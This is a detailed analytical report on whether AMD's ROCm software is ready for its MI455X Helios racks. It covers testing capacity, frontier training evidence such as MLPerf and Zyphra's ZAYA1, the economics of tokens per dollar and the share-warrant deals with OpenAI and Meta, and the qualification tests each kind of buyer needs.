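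TheRock also can't run tests on a chip it doesn't have. A server without a GPU can compile MI455X code, so SGLang was able to publish a nightly package in July before the project had an MI455X to run it on. TheRock also doesn't control the rules for merging changes into vLLM or SGLang, so even an excellent ROCm release can stop working well with a version of either engine released a week later.

### Too few GPUs to test on

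A shortage of stable GPU clusters inside AMD slows all of this work. According to Shan and colleagues, AMD's engineers have enough GPUs for single-server tests but nowhere near enough for distributed inference. Whenever AMD moves a team to another cloud provider, engineers have to set up the machines and their network again before they can trust a test result.

The size of a test limits how often a project can run it. Suppose a project receives 100 proposed changes a day and tests each for two hours on eight GPUs. That takes 100 × 2 × 8 = 1,600 GPU-hours a day, enough to keep about 67 GPUs busy around the clock. If every change also needed one hour on a full 72-GPU Helios rack, the extra tests would take 100 × 72 = 7,200 GPU-hours a day, or 300 GPUs, more than four racks. No project is likely to get that much hardware, so it has to run full-rack tests less often, probably once a night, and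 failures will reach the main version before anyone sees them.

The new instruction set adds to the testing required. A change to shared code now needs testing on both the MI355X and the MI455X, because it may work with groups of 64 threads but fail with groups of 32. Chips can also differ between revisions. In November, AMD gave rocBLAS a separate set of kernels for one revision of the MI455X, so tests on early samples may not fully represent the chips in customers' racks.

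AMD's engineers ran vLLM on a simulated MI455X before they had many real ones, which let them check whether a kernel gave the right answer. This kind of simulator is far too slow for large models and doesn't show how fast the real chip will be. Shan and colleagues also recommend tools such as DynoSim, which simulate distributed inference so that engineers can rule out poor setups before using real GPUs. Neither kind of simulator would reveal a bad cable or a fault that appears only after hours of heavy traffic.

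Shan and colleagues expected AMD to add 8,000 GPUs for its developers in the second half of 2026. These are all MI355X or MI325X chips, which will help with vLLM's gating tests and the Kubernetes gap but can't run MI455X machine code. To run that code, AMD has to keep some of its new MI455X racks instead of selling them.

### How customers got ahead of the support lists

Fifteen days after Lisa Su said that AMD's lead customers were running their latest models on Helios, AMD released a version of ROCm that didn't list the MI455X as supported. This doesn't contradict her statement, because the lead customers don't depend on the standard release.

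AMD can give large customers unpublished software and send engineers to fix whatever breaks. The firmware table suggests that it is doing something like this. AMD tells operators to match their firmware, driver and ROCm versions but publishes no combination for the MI455X, so customers with working racks must be getting this information from AMD or the rack's manufacturer.

The customers can also do much of the work themselves. OpenAI writes its own fast kernels in Gluon, and Anthropic has its own inference software, so neither has to wait for AMD to add the chip to vLLM's list of supported hardware. The compiler's support for the MI455X is public, so their engineers can build and tune kernels for it without AMD's libraries. Some of these engineers had months to prepare, since AMD's MI455X code was already appearing in public in the spring.

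Su's statement also included no speeds, error rates or numbers of users, and she didn't say whether customers were using disaggregation or WideEP across a whole rack. A laboratory could truthfully say that its latest model runs on Helios even if it had split the model over just eight GPUs and served a few thousand employees. Strong performance on a handful of models, with AMD's best engineers on call, would be a good result for a new chip, but it would be weak evidence of how well the chip would work for other models and customers.

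Those later customers are the ones the support lists affect. A company that receives a Helios rack from Dell or Lenovo this winter may plan to install the standard version of vLLM and call the manufacturer when something fails. If AMD still hasn't listed the chip by then, the company will need AMD or the manufacturer to name a tested combination of firmware, driver, ROCm and serving engine, and promise to support it through the next few releases.

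## Can frontier models be trained on AMD's software?

AMD's software can train small language models well, but no company appears to have announced a frontier model trained mainly on AMD GPUs. When AMD released ROCm 10, it said the platform "trains and serves frontier AI models across industries" but didn't name any frontier model that a lab had trained on it. Labs often keep their training hardware private, so an unannounced run is possible. The runs that companies have described in detail are far smaller than frontier runs.

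### What training needs that inference doesn't

The multiplication Y = XW is the whole job in inference. In training, the software must also work backwards from the model's error. Let G hold the effect on the error of a small change in each entry of Y. The software then computes two more products:

- XᵀG, which shows how to adjust the weights in W
- GWᵀ, which it passes back to the previous layer

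For each matrix multiplication in inference, training adds two more to compute gradients. Each takes as many operations as the original, so a multiplication that needs 550 billion operations in inference needs 1.65 trillion in training. The three multiplications read their matrices in different layouts, and AMD has to supply a fast kernel for each.

A faulty kernel also does more damage in training than in inference, where it spoils some answers and the operator can replace it. During training, the error enters the weights, and every later step builds on them. The only symptom may be a model that learns slightly worse than expected, which engineers might not notice for days.

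A large training run uses thousands of GPUs, each of which processes different examples. After every step, the GPUs add up their gradients (the proposed changes to the weights) so that they all make the same update. This operation is called an AllReduce. It is one of several collectives, which are operations that every GPU in a group takes part in, so one slow network link can delay the whole group.

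Failures become routine at this scale. Suppose each GPU, with its share of cables and network cards, fails once in five years on average. A cluster of 10,080 GPUs then has a failure about every 4.3 hours. If the software saves its progress every half hour, a failure destroys 15 minutes of work on average, and restarting might take another 15. The cluster would lose about 11 percent of its time. Faster saving and restarting can recover much of that time, as can software that keeps running without the broken GPU.

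Engineers also need repeatable results. If the error suddenly jumps during training, they want to rerun the same steps from a saved point to find out whether the data, a bug or a bad chip caused it. This is hard because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a new library version may change the order. AMD releases ROCm about every six weeks, so a team would probably stay on one version for an entire run. That should become easier as AMD moves its packages to a new repository that lets one machine hold several versions.

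### Model FLOPs utilization

Engineers measure a training system's efficiency by its model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into calculations the model requires:

MFU = (operations per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of GPUs × peak operations per second per GPU)

Training takes about six operations per token for each weight the model uses: one multiplication and one addition going forward, and twice as many going back. A model that uses 400 billion weights per token therefore needs about 2.4 trillion operations per token. Suppose one Helios rack trains it at 210,000 tokens a second, using 8-bit arithmetic:

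- Useful work: 2.4 × 10¹² × 210,000 = 5.04 × 10¹⁷ operations a second
- Peak speed: 72 × 20 × 10¹⁵ = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations a second
- MFU: 5.04 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 1.44 × 10¹⁸ = 35 percent

At that rate, 140 racks would process 100 trillion tokens in about 39 days. If weaker kernels or slower communication cut the MFU to 28 percent, the run would take 49 days and use an extra 2.4 million GPU-hours. AMD's rack is about 14 percent faster than Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack in peak 8-bit speed, but that wouldn't make up for the loss.

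MFU depends on which peak speed goes into the formula, so a team that switches from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers may finish training sooner with a lower MFU. Teams also tend to measure it while everything is working, which leaves out the hours lost to failures.

### RCCL, Primus and the frameworks

RCCL is AMD's library for collectives. In ROCm 10, AMD let GPUs start network transfers without the server's processor and added a faster method for gathering data across servers. It also improved fault recovery in long jobs and shortened start-up "across hundreds of GPUs". Frontier runs use many thousands of GPUs, and AMD's engineers can't often try RCCL at that size because they lack machines even for tests on a few servers.

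*Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of Primus, AMD's training framework. The main part gives users a single command line and one set of configuration files for existing frameworks, namely Nvidia's open-source Megatron-LM and Megatron-Bridge and the PyTorch team's TorchTitan. Primus-Turbo swaps in AMD's fast kernels without changing a framework's source code. Primus-SaFE monitors the cluster and handles failures.

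This is a sensible design for winning over Nvidia's users, because a team that already trains with Megatron can keep much of its setup. But it leaves AMD following a framework that Nvidia leads. ROCm also supports JAX, though not yet officially on the MI455X.

AMD based its claim of a 2.4-fold gain in training speed on tests of small models on one server. AMD (2026) warns that the result depends on the workload and should not be presented as a general gain from ROCm 10.

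### Zyphra's ZAYA1

Shan and colleagues recall that AMD's software was "broken" when SemiAnalysis compared the MI300X with Nvidia's H100 in late 2024. Within a year, the AI company Zyphra had trained a competitive small model using MI300X GPUs and AMD's Pollara network cards. Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues (2025) explain how in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform*.

ZAYA1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 8.3 billion weights, of which it uses 760 million for each token. Zyphra trained it on 8 trillion tokens, mostly from the web, and then on 4 trillion with more code and mathematics. Zyphra then used about 2 trillion more to help the model handle longer texts and reason better. The base model performed about as well as Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B.

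The team had to fit both the model and the software to the chip. It tested matrix multiplications of many sizes, found that the MI300X needed about 200 billion operations in one multiplication to reach full speed, and chose the model's dimensions accordingly. The team also built tables listing the fastest library kernel for each size. It wrote its own HIP kernels for normalization and for parts of Muon, the method it used to update the weights. It used a heavily modified Megatron-LM as the framework, with some kernels and monitoring tools from Primus.

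Communication needed similar attention. Each GPU held a full copy of the model, so at two bytes per number it had 16.6 GB of gradients to share after every step. In a simple AllReduce, where the data travels round one big ring of GPUs, each link has to carry nearly twice that amount. A 400-gigabit network card moves 50 GB a second, so the exchange would take about 0.66 seconds. Zyphra used a two-level method instead:

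1. The eight GPUs in a server add up their gradients over the server's internal links, and each keeps one eighth of the total, or about 2.1 GB.
2. Each GPU exchanges its eighth with the GPUs in the same position in the other servers, through its own network card. This takes about 0.08 seconds.
3. The GPUs in each server share the results with one another.

Zyphra could hide most of the remaining communication time by sending some gradients while the GPUs were still computing others. Small messages waste time on fixed overheads, while very large ones leave less computation to overlap with, so the team made its messages just big enough to use the network's full bandwidth.

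The links between GPUs in an MI300X server can cause problems for software written for Nvidia's servers. Nvidia connects the GPUs through a switch, so any two can communicate at full speed. In an MI300X server, each GPU has a separate 64 GB/s link to each of the other seven. Each GPU can reach about 450 GB/s when all eight communicate together, but only 64 GB/s when it communicates with just one other. Zyphra's first rule was therefore to spread a job over all eight GPUs in a server or not to split it at all.

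Anthony and colleagues conclude that AMD's hardware and software are "mature and optimized enough for competitive large-scale pretraining". Some of them work for AMD and some for IBM, which took part in the project, but the finished model, ZAYA1, is good evidence for the claim at its scale. Training it took about 6 × 10²² operations. The 400-billion-weight example above would need nearly 4,000 times as many.

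Zyphra's run was smaller than a frontier run, and it also avoided the most difficult communication between GPUs. The MI300X has 192 GB of memory, so Zyphra didn't have to divide the model's weights among GPUs. It split only the data that tracks past updates and, for longer texts, the text itself. The large memory is an advantage of AMD's chips for models of this size, but a frontier lab has to split its layers and experts over many GPUs and keep them exchanging results throughout each step.

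Zyphra trained a reasoning model on the same hardware, described in May in the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026). It used the stack for the main training, the extension to long texts and fine-tuning on worked examples. Zyphra left much larger models, and other ways of splitting models across processors, to future work.

### MLPerf Training

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to bring a model to a fixed level of quality. In June 2026, AMD's MI355X came within about 5 percent of Nvidia's B200 on two language-model tests with eight GPUs each. One test trains Llama 3.1 8B from scratch. AMD led that benchmark's development, according to *Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Training v5.1 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2025). The other test fine-tunes Llama 2 70B with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

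Since November 2025, AMD's software had improved by 13 percent on the first test and 19 percent on the second, on unchanged MI355X chips. Ten partners also entered systems with AMD GPUs. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), a collection of entrants' statements, AMD says its partners' language-model times were within 6 percent of its own. This is encouraging for buyers because it suggests that other companies can match AMD's results by following its instructions.

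There is less evidence on training across several servers. Quantum Zeitgeist's *AMD GPUs Achieve Record LLM Training Speed with MangoBoost System* reports that MangoBoost, which makes network cards and AI software, fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 32 MI300X GPUs for the June 2025 round. AMD submitted its own first multi-server entries a year later, training an image model called FLUX.1. The larger entry ran on 512 GPUs in Oracle's cloud and took 74.44 minutes, according to Oracle (2026). NVIDIA (2026) trained the same model on 512 GB300 GPUs in 17.1 minutes. The GB300 is a much newer chip than the MI300X, so the difference in time doesn't isolate the effect of the software.

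| Round | Model | GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 32 AMD MI300X | 10.91 minutes |
| June 2026 | FLUX.1 | 512 AMD MI300X | 74.44 minutes |
| June 2026 | FLUX.1 | 512 Nvidia GB300 | 17.1 minutes |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 | 8,192 Nvidia GB300 | 2.02 minutes |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 Nvidia Vera Rubin | About 4 minutes |

AMD points out that nobody used more than 512 GPUs for FLUX.1 in that round. But the cloud company CoreWeave used 8,192 Nvidia GPUs for DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model that is much more like frontier models than FLUX.1 is. Going from 2,048 to 8,192 GPUs cut the time from 5.54 minutes to 2.02, so four times the hardware gave 2.7 times the speed. CoreWeave called this scaling "near-linear", which overstates an efficiency of 69 percent.

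Portable code can also slow training, as FLUX.1 shows. When AMD replaced a Triton normalization kernel with one written in HIP, the whole training run became 28 percent faster. Merging neighbouring operations with PyTorch's compiler added only about 4 percent.

*Posts by Sathish Sanjeevi* says AMD entered five of the seven benchmarks in the round of 16 November 2026, its widest coverage so far. The new ones were a recommendation model and gpt-oss-20b, a small mixture-of-experts language model. AMD evidently left out DeepSeek-V3 and the test of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Those two are probably the closest in the suite to what frontier labs do. All of AMD's own results came from the MI350 series, so the round provides no evidence about Helios.

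Nvidia entered its new Vera Rubin rack in the same round. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that it was up to twice as fast per GPU as the GB300 rack, and that Nvidia achieved 97 percent scaling efficiency when going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs. The largest runs used 10,240 Nvidia GPUs. Microsoft's Azure, which is also one of AMD's biggest customers, did one of them.

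Benchmark runs last minutes or hours, so even Nvidia's results don't test recovery from failures over several months. Nvidia's evidence of such recovery is the many frontier models that labs have trained on its GPUs. The Frontier and El Capitan supercomputers, two of the world's largest, use AMD's GPUs and ROCm. They show that AMD's chips can work together in very large numbers, though scientific simulations exchange data between chips differently from AI training, and both machines use another company's network.

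### Training with 4-bit numbers

AMD got its June results partly by training in the 4-bit MXFP4 format. The format doubles peak arithmetic speed compared with 8-bit numbers, but its rounding errors can stop a model from learning.

One very large number in an MXFP4 block forces up the shared scaling factor, and its small neighbours then round to zero. AMD reduces this problem by mixing the numbers in groups of 16 before rounding, which spreads a large value over the whole group. The mixing is a multiplication by a fixed matrix H, called a Hadamard matrix, for which HHᵀ is the identity. If the software multiplies one matrix by H and the other by Hᵀ, the two cancel:

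(XH)(HᵀW) = XW

The product is therefore unchanged except for the rounding, which now does less harm.

AMD's engineers found that the weight gradient, XᵀG, caused most of the instability. Randomizing the rounding or the mixing didn't stop it, but a fixed mixing matrix worked well enough to train Llama 3.1 8B in 4-bit arithmetic from start to finish. Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B the same way didn't reach the required quality, so AMD kept an 8-bit copy of the weights in the server's main memory and switched to it for the last part of the run.

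It isn't clear how well this recipe would work for a frontier model. Llama 3.1 8B is small, and the fine-tuning test uses LoRA, which doesn't change the 70 billion original weights, so the test skips the weight gradients for nearly all of the model. A lab can instead train in 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, but more slowly. On the MI455X, it could also try NVFP4 once the kernels are ready.

### How Helios changes the problem

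Training a large model takes more memory than one server has. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per weight, including the gradients and the record of past updates. DeepSeek-V3 would therefore take up about 10.7 TB, not counting intermediate results. A server with eight MI355X GPUs has 2.3 TB, so the model has to be spread over at least five servers, which must communicate constantly over the slow network between them. A Helios rack has 31 TB, about three times what the model would take up.

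The links inside the rack are also much easier to program. *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026) describes a fault-tolerant network in which every GPU can reach any other through a single switch. Two GPUs can exchange data at 1.8 TB a second in each direction, 28 times as fast as a pair in Zyphra's servers. Programmers no longer have to involve every GPU in a transfer to get full speed, so training code designed for Nvidia's switched racks should suit Helios better than it suited AMD's older machines.

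But a larger group is more fragile. If a lab spreads a model's experts over all 72 GPUs, one broken GPU stops the entire group. The lab could train on 64 and keep eight as spares, but that would leave 11 percent of the rack's GPUs idle most of the time. The backplane problems that SemiAnalysis described in July would disrupt training more than inference, where an operator can send requests to another rack.

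Each GPU will usually connect to other racks through two of AMD's Vulcano network cards, which together carry 200 GB a second. That is a ninth of the speed inside the rack, so the software should keep the heaviest traffic within a rack and send mainly gradients between racks.

Training traffic is difficult for an ordinary Ethernet network, which assigns each stream of data to one path and keeps it there. This works for a large website, whose thousands of small streams spread roughly evenly across the paths, but a training job has a few enormous streams that start at the same moment. If eight streams each pick one of eight paths at random, the chance that they all pick different paths is 8! ÷ 8⁸, or about 0.24 percent. At least two streams will almost always share a path while another path is empty, and every GPU has to wait for the slower streams.

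The Vulcano card spreads each stream's packets across all available paths. The packets then arrive out of order, so the card writes each one directly to its place in GPU memory and requests only the missing ones again. It also tracks how busy each path is and moves traffic off busy paths before a queue forms. If a link fails, the card can shift traffic to other paths within milliseconds, so the job keeps running.

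Shan and colleagues say Nvidia's network cards and switches already solve the same problem. AMD's version follows an open standard and works with other companies' switches, which gives buyers more choice. AMD now has to show that the cards, the switches and RCCL perform well together on thousands of GPUs.

### What customers plan to do with Helios

TBR summarizes the plans that AMD and its customers had announced by July:

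| Customer | Plans for Helios |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Inference for frontier models, Azure's AI services and customers' applications |
| OpenAI | First racks in the fourth quarter of 2026 and faster deployment in 2027 |
| Anthropic | Up to two gigawatts, starting in the first half of 2027, and joint engineering in which Claude helps improve ROCm |
| Meta | Tests of its workloads |

Only Microsoft's entry specifies a use for frontier models, which is inference. OpenAI's and Anthropic's orders are large enough to support training, but we can't tell from their size alone how the chips will be used. Anthropic's head of compute described moving only one piece of its software to AMD's chips, and that was also for inference. Most of Meta's orders are for the halved MI455X, which is meant for recommendation systems. Shan and colleagues call that chip "terrible" for both training and serving language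 models.

These labs could start cautiously with reinforcement learning. Much of the work is generating answers, which is inference, so a lab could do that part on Helios and keep updating the weights on Nvidia GPUs or Google's TPUs. Because of rounding, the same model gives slightly different probabilities on different chips, and the updates can become unstable if those probabilities differ too much. Still, a mistake would be easier to reverse than one in a months-long run that depended entirely on AMD.

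AMD can grow without winning frontier training soon. It estimates that inference will account for about 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in 2026. A lab that moves its inference to AMD's Helios racks can use the freed Nvidia GPUs for training, so AMD could sell it many racks before the lab has to rely on ROCm to train its next large model.

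## What software shortfalls cost, and what each kind of buyer needs

Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*, reports that a Helios rack costs $5 million to $5.5 million. Over four years, the midpoint of $5.25 million is about $2.08 per GPU-hour, before electricity, buildings and staff. The buyer pays this even when poor software leaves a GPU waiting for data, repeating failed work or standing idle. AMD's claim of up to 30 percent more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack therefore depends on ROCm as well as the hardware.

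### How AMD reached 30 percent

According to the footnotes to AMD's launch announcement, the figure is an estimate for one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with 32,000-token prompts and 8,000-token answers. AMD estimated the throughput of both racks at low, medium and high interactivity and divided it by its own forecast of hourly GPU prices. In a longer account, AMD (2026) estimates that Helios leads in throughput per GPU by up to 15, 12 and 10 percent at the three levels.

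Those leads average about 12 percent, so the rest must come from lower prices. AMD must have assumed that an hour on a Helios GPU would cost about 14 percent less than an hour on a Vera Rubin GPU (1.12 ÷ 1.30 = 0.86). The footnotes give neither price. A buyer quoted the same hourly price for both would get only the lead in throughput.

Futurum's *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* calls the extra memory "the most defensible" of AMD's claims, but the serving engine has to use it. AMD's estimate also assumes much shorter exchanges than the coding sessions in SemiAnalysis's AgentX test, where poor cache handling badly hurt the performance of AMD's older chips.

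In July, AMD measured the MI455X at up to 34 times the throughput of the MI355X on DeepSeek V4 Flash at high interactivity, and calculated that each token would cost up to 18 times less. AMD warns that it used pre-production or reference hardware. The comparison is also with AMD's own older chip, so it can't confirm a lead over Nvidia. *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar* (Hart, 2026) reports a November MLPerf result of 21,333 tokens a second per GPU on DeepSeek-R1, which AMD says beats Nvidia's published Vera Rubin result by up to 30 percent. The article is a weak source for such an important number. It also describes an Offline test, which sets no limit on how long each user waits, so the result doesn't show what throughput an interactive service would get.

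### Where the advantage disappears

Let r be the share of AMD's projected throughput that Helios delivers in practice. If prices stay as AMD assumed and Nvidia's rack performs as projected, Helios produces 1.3 × r times as many tokens per dollar. The two racks are level when

r = 1 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.77.

A software shortfall of 23 percent would therefore wipe out the whole advantage. If the hourly prices turn out equal, a much smaller shortfall is enough:

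| Comparison | AMD's projected lead | Helios loses it below |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's assumed prices | 30% | 77% of projected throughput |
| Equal prices, low interactivity | 15% | 87% |
| Equal prices, medium interactivity | 12% | 89% |
| Equal prices, high interactivity | 10% | 91% |

A shortfall of 23 percent is quite possible on a new chip. Even the older MI355X reached only 67 percent of the B200's peak throughput on Kimi K2.5 in March. Small losses can also combine into a large one. If the kernels run at 92 percent of the expected speed, communication between GPUs cuts output to 92 percent of what remains, and the rack is available 92 percent of the time, the buyer gets 78 percent of the expected output (0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92).

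Nvidia's rack may fall short of its projected throughput too. If it delivers 90 percent, Helios breaks even at 0.90 ÷ 1.3, or 69 percent, of its own projection. Software also improves after a purchase. A rack that delivers 60 percent of its projected throughput in the first year and 95 percent in each of the next three averages 86 percent over its four-year life. Buyers should ask how quickly AMD has fixed software problems with comparable models, as well as how fast the rack runs on arrival.

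### Engineers and idle racks

The next figures are illustrative. They use the midpoint of Mujtaba's price range, and the other numbers are assumptions. A buyer keeps its Helios racks for four years and hires ten extra engineers, at $500,000 a year each, to make the software work. It loses the first three months to faults and debugging, after which Helios delivers 90 percent of its projected throughput. Nvidia's racks start on time, perform as projected and need no extra staff. The comparison becomes

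1.3 × 0.90 × (45 ÷ 48) ÷ (1 + engineering cost ÷ rack cost).

| | 10 racks | 100 racks | 1,000 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the Helios racks | $52.5 million | $525 million | $5.25 billion |
| Extra engineers over four years | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Tokens per dollar compared with Vera Rubin | 21% fewer | 6% more | 9% more |

A very large buyer would probably hire more than ten engineers, but it wouldn't need 100 times as many as a buyer with ten racks, because one improved kernel can run on every rack. Based on AMD's projection, each Helios rack saves about $1.6 million compared with buying the same output from Nvidia. A buyer would need 13 racks to pay for the ten engineers, even with no delay and full throughput. Smaller buyers would usually do better to rent from a company that spreads the engineering cost over many customers.

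The table probably understates the cost of delay. A rack is most valuable in its first months, because AMD plans to sell a faster one every year. The buyer also pays for buildings and networks while the racks stand idle. Shan and colleagues estimate that the network between racks in a very large cluster costs about $8,000 per GPU, which adds $576,000 to the price of each rack.

### Shares in return for orders

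OpenAI and Meta have very different incentives from other buyers, because AMD has promised them shares if they buy enough GPUs. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, describes a warrant that lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. The first batch vests after AMD delivers one gigawatt of GPUs. To receive all the shares, OpenAI must buy six gigawatts, and AMD's share price must pass a series of targets that ends at $600. The warrant expires in October 2030. Meta's warrant, described in AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), has the same number of shares, one-cent price and final target, but expires in February 2031. Each company is bound to buy only the first gigawatt.

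SemiAnalysis's estimate that the shares could return up to 105 percent of the purchase price is arithmetically plausible. At $600 each, 160 million shares are worth $96 billion. If that is 105 percent of the price, six gigawatts cost about $91 billion, or $15 billion per gigawatt. That is consistent with AMD (2026), which reported that its finance chief, Jean Hu, expected the Meta deal to bring in "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt". But the percentage depends on the price of the hardware. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's deal could be worth more than $100 billion, and at $120 billion the shares would return 80 percent.

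The filings support calling this a discount. Under its terms, the OpenAI warrant is a "material inducement" to sign the supply agreement, and both companies agree to treat the arrangement as a sales discount or allowance for tax purposes. How such warrants affect AMD's accounts was one of the main topics of its November earnings call, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026).

If a customer expects to get half the purchase price back, Helios would break even at about 38 percent of projected throughput instead of 77 percent, ignoring other costs. With a full rebate, almost any useful output would justify the purchase.

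But even a free rack uses electricity, and a lab with a limited supply has to choose which racks to run. SiliconANGLE quotes Lisa Su claiming a lead of 10 to 15 percent "at fixed rack power". If Helios delivers less than about 87 to 91 percent of what AMD projects, Nvidia's racks would produce more tokens from the same electricity. A lab with plenty of money but too little power therefore still has a strong reason to insist on good software.

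In its arrangement with Anthropic, AMD instead committed to invest up to $5 billion in the company, TBR reports. At $15 billion per gigawatt, the full $5 billion would equal about a sixth of the bill for the full two gigawatts. The investment helps Anthropic pay for the racks, but AMD receives a stake in return, so it is less of a discount than almost-free shares are.

### What these orders say about the software

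OpenAI's and Meta's orders don't show that ROCm would be good enough if AMD's chips sold at full price. Meta also agreed to buy millions of Nvidia chips days before it announced its AMD deal, so it wasn't replacing Nvidia.

The warrants give both customers a reason to improve the software. Each batch of shares comes with technical and commercial conditions, and OpenAI says vesting depends partly on milestones it must reach itself. AMD has redacted the details from OpenAI's published warrant, so outsiders can't tell whether the racks must reach a particular speed or reliability.

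ABI Research argues that improvements to ROCm's libraries and kernels made for Meta will largely carry over to other customers. Improvements to the compiler, the drivers and communication between GPUs are likely to carry over. This is less likely for the kernels that matter most to language models, because most of the chips Meta ordered are a halved version for recommendation systems.

Later orders will be more informative, especially those from customers without share deals. But even some of those orders could earn shares for OpenAI, because its warrant also counts GPUs that approved third parties buy on its behalf. The published part of the filing doesn't name these buyers. If Microsoft is one, racks it buys for OpenAI's use could count toward the warrant.

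In its second-quarter results, AMD (2026) listed the cloud companies Oracle, Vultr, TensorWave and Cirrascale among those deploying its Helios racks. Repeat orders from such companies would be good evidence that ordinary customers can use the racks, provided AMD isn't the main renter. AMD rents machines from cloud providers for its own engineers, so some of its customers may also be its suppliers.

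### What each buyer should test

No buyer or cloud provider appears to have published a detailed account of how it qualified Helios. The known faults in AMD's software, and the different things that buyers depend on, suggest these tests:

| | Frontier lab | Cloud provider | Enterprise with packaged software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare token probabilities with those from its current chips | Score popular models with every engine and number format on offer | Rerun several months of real jobs and compare the results |
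| Sustained throughput | Replay its own traffic on full racks for two weeks | Run many tenants at once for a week and see whether they slow one another | Check response times at the busiest hour of the month |
| Recovery | Disconnect a GPU, a tray and a switch during a job | Replace a tray while other tenants keep working | Restore the application after a failure, using only the manual |
| Upgrades | Move one rack to a new ROCm version and reproduce old results | Update the driver beneath customers' old and new containers, then reverse the update | Install a security fix without losing the vendor's certification |
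| Support | Report a compiler or firmware bug and see who fixes it | Report a slow link and see who takes responsibility | Call the software vendor with a test fault and time the answer |

Buyers should compare AMD's speeds with those of a rented Nvidia Vera Rubin rack running the same traffic. AMD's public projection gives percentages rather than tokens per second, so a buyer who wants to hold AMD to it needs the absolute figures in the contract.

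Accuracy tests have to cover the batch sizes and features the buyer will use, since AMD's unfixed DeepSeek-R1 fault appeared at only one batch size. That fault lowered the GSM8K score by 14 points, which is easy to see, but small drops are harder to detect. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score of 94 percent has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. To distinguish 94 from 93 percent, a buyer would need roughly 5,000 questions on each system, or fewer if it compared the answers question by question.

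### A frontier lab with its own kernel engineers

A lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic relies mainly on AMD for the compiler, runtime, driver, firmware and communication between GPUs, since it can write most of the rest itself. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI and AMD engineers were already running GPT-class workloads together in July.

The lab can't fix the firmware, though, because it doesn't have the source code, and no kernel engineer can repair unreliable memory. Arithmetic errors that produce no warning are the most dangerous fault for a lab. The lab should therefore run identical calculations on many GPUs, repeat them after the racks have been hot and busy for days, and investigate any difference that rounding can't explain.

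The lab can test how Helios's internal network recovers from a failure by disconnecting a switch during a job. According to Shan and colleagues, each GPU has six lanes to each of 12 switch chips, with two chips in every switch tray. If one chip fails, each GPU should keep 11/12 of its bandwidth, or 92 percent. If a whole tray fails, each GPU should keep 83 percent. The job may continue at about the expected speed, hang or have to restart from a saved point. A hang would suggest that the software can't yet use the spare paths.

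A lab can accept a few weeks of slow performance if AMD's engineers are on site and the problem is in code that either team can change. Before moving an important service or a long training run to AMD hardware, the lab should insist on two weeks without an unexplained wrong result and on a written commitment from AMD to fix firmware faults.

### A cloud provider with many tenants

A cloud provider doesn't choose its customers' models, so it needs far more of ROCm to work. One customer may train a small model while another serves a large one and a third tries to run old CUDA code. The provider relies on the driver, firmware, monitoring tools and network, on Kubernetes to place jobs, and on ready-made packages of PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang.

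The provider also has to keep its GPUs rented. The rack alone costs $2.08 per GPU-hour, so the provider must charge $2.60 to recover that cost if customers rent 80 percent of the hours, and $3.47 if they rent 60 percent. Weak software can reduce both the price customers will pay and the hours they rent. The provider can tolerate a slow kernel for a rare model, or a failed tray if it keeps a spare. A driver fault that forces it to restart a whole rack is much more serious, because it could interrupt the work of 18 tenants, each renting one four-GPU tray.

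The provider needs to test separately whether tenants are isolated from each other. It can fill a tray's GPU memory with a known pattern, end the rental and check whether the next tenant can read any of it. It should also measure the speed that other tenants get while one sends as much traffic as possible through the rack's shared switches. AMD advertises security features for the whole rack, but the provider will have to answer to its customers if those features fail.

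Upgrades are harder for a cloud provider than for a lab because some tenants will want each new version of ROCm and others will refuse to change anything. Tenants on the same machine can use different ROCm containers but must share its driver and firmware. The provider needs a list from AMD of which old and new containers work with each driver, and it should test the combinations its customers use most. It should also run its own nightly tests of AMD's network cards on Kubernetes; the llm-d project had no such tests in July.

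The provider's contract should name one company that must investigate first when a job slows down, regardless of whose product is at fault. It should also give wrong answers the same top priority as outages, since AMD declined to prioritize the DeepSeek-R1 accuracy bug.

### An enterprise with packaged software

A bank, hospital or manufacturer that buys finished applications may never use ROCm directly, but it needs its software vendor, server maker and operating system to all support the same GPU, driver and ROCm version. IDC says enterprise buyers consider software readiness, simple operation and deployment time, and that total cost of ownership matters as much to them as raw computing power.

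Such a buyer can often tolerate lower speed. If a document-search system takes three seconds to answer instead of two, few employees will complain. But the company can't repair a broken kernel, and it may not notice an answer that is slightly wrong. It needs the application's vendor to certify it in writing for the exact GPU, because support for the MI355X doesn't guarantee that an application will run on the MI455X. Without that certification, good results in the company's own trial won't oblige the vendor to help when something breaks.

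Even with certification, the company should run the old and new systems side by side through at least one full business cycle, such as a month-end close at a bank. It should decide beforehand how much the results may differ. A search tool can rank two similar documents in a different order without harm, but a payment system may have to match to the cent.

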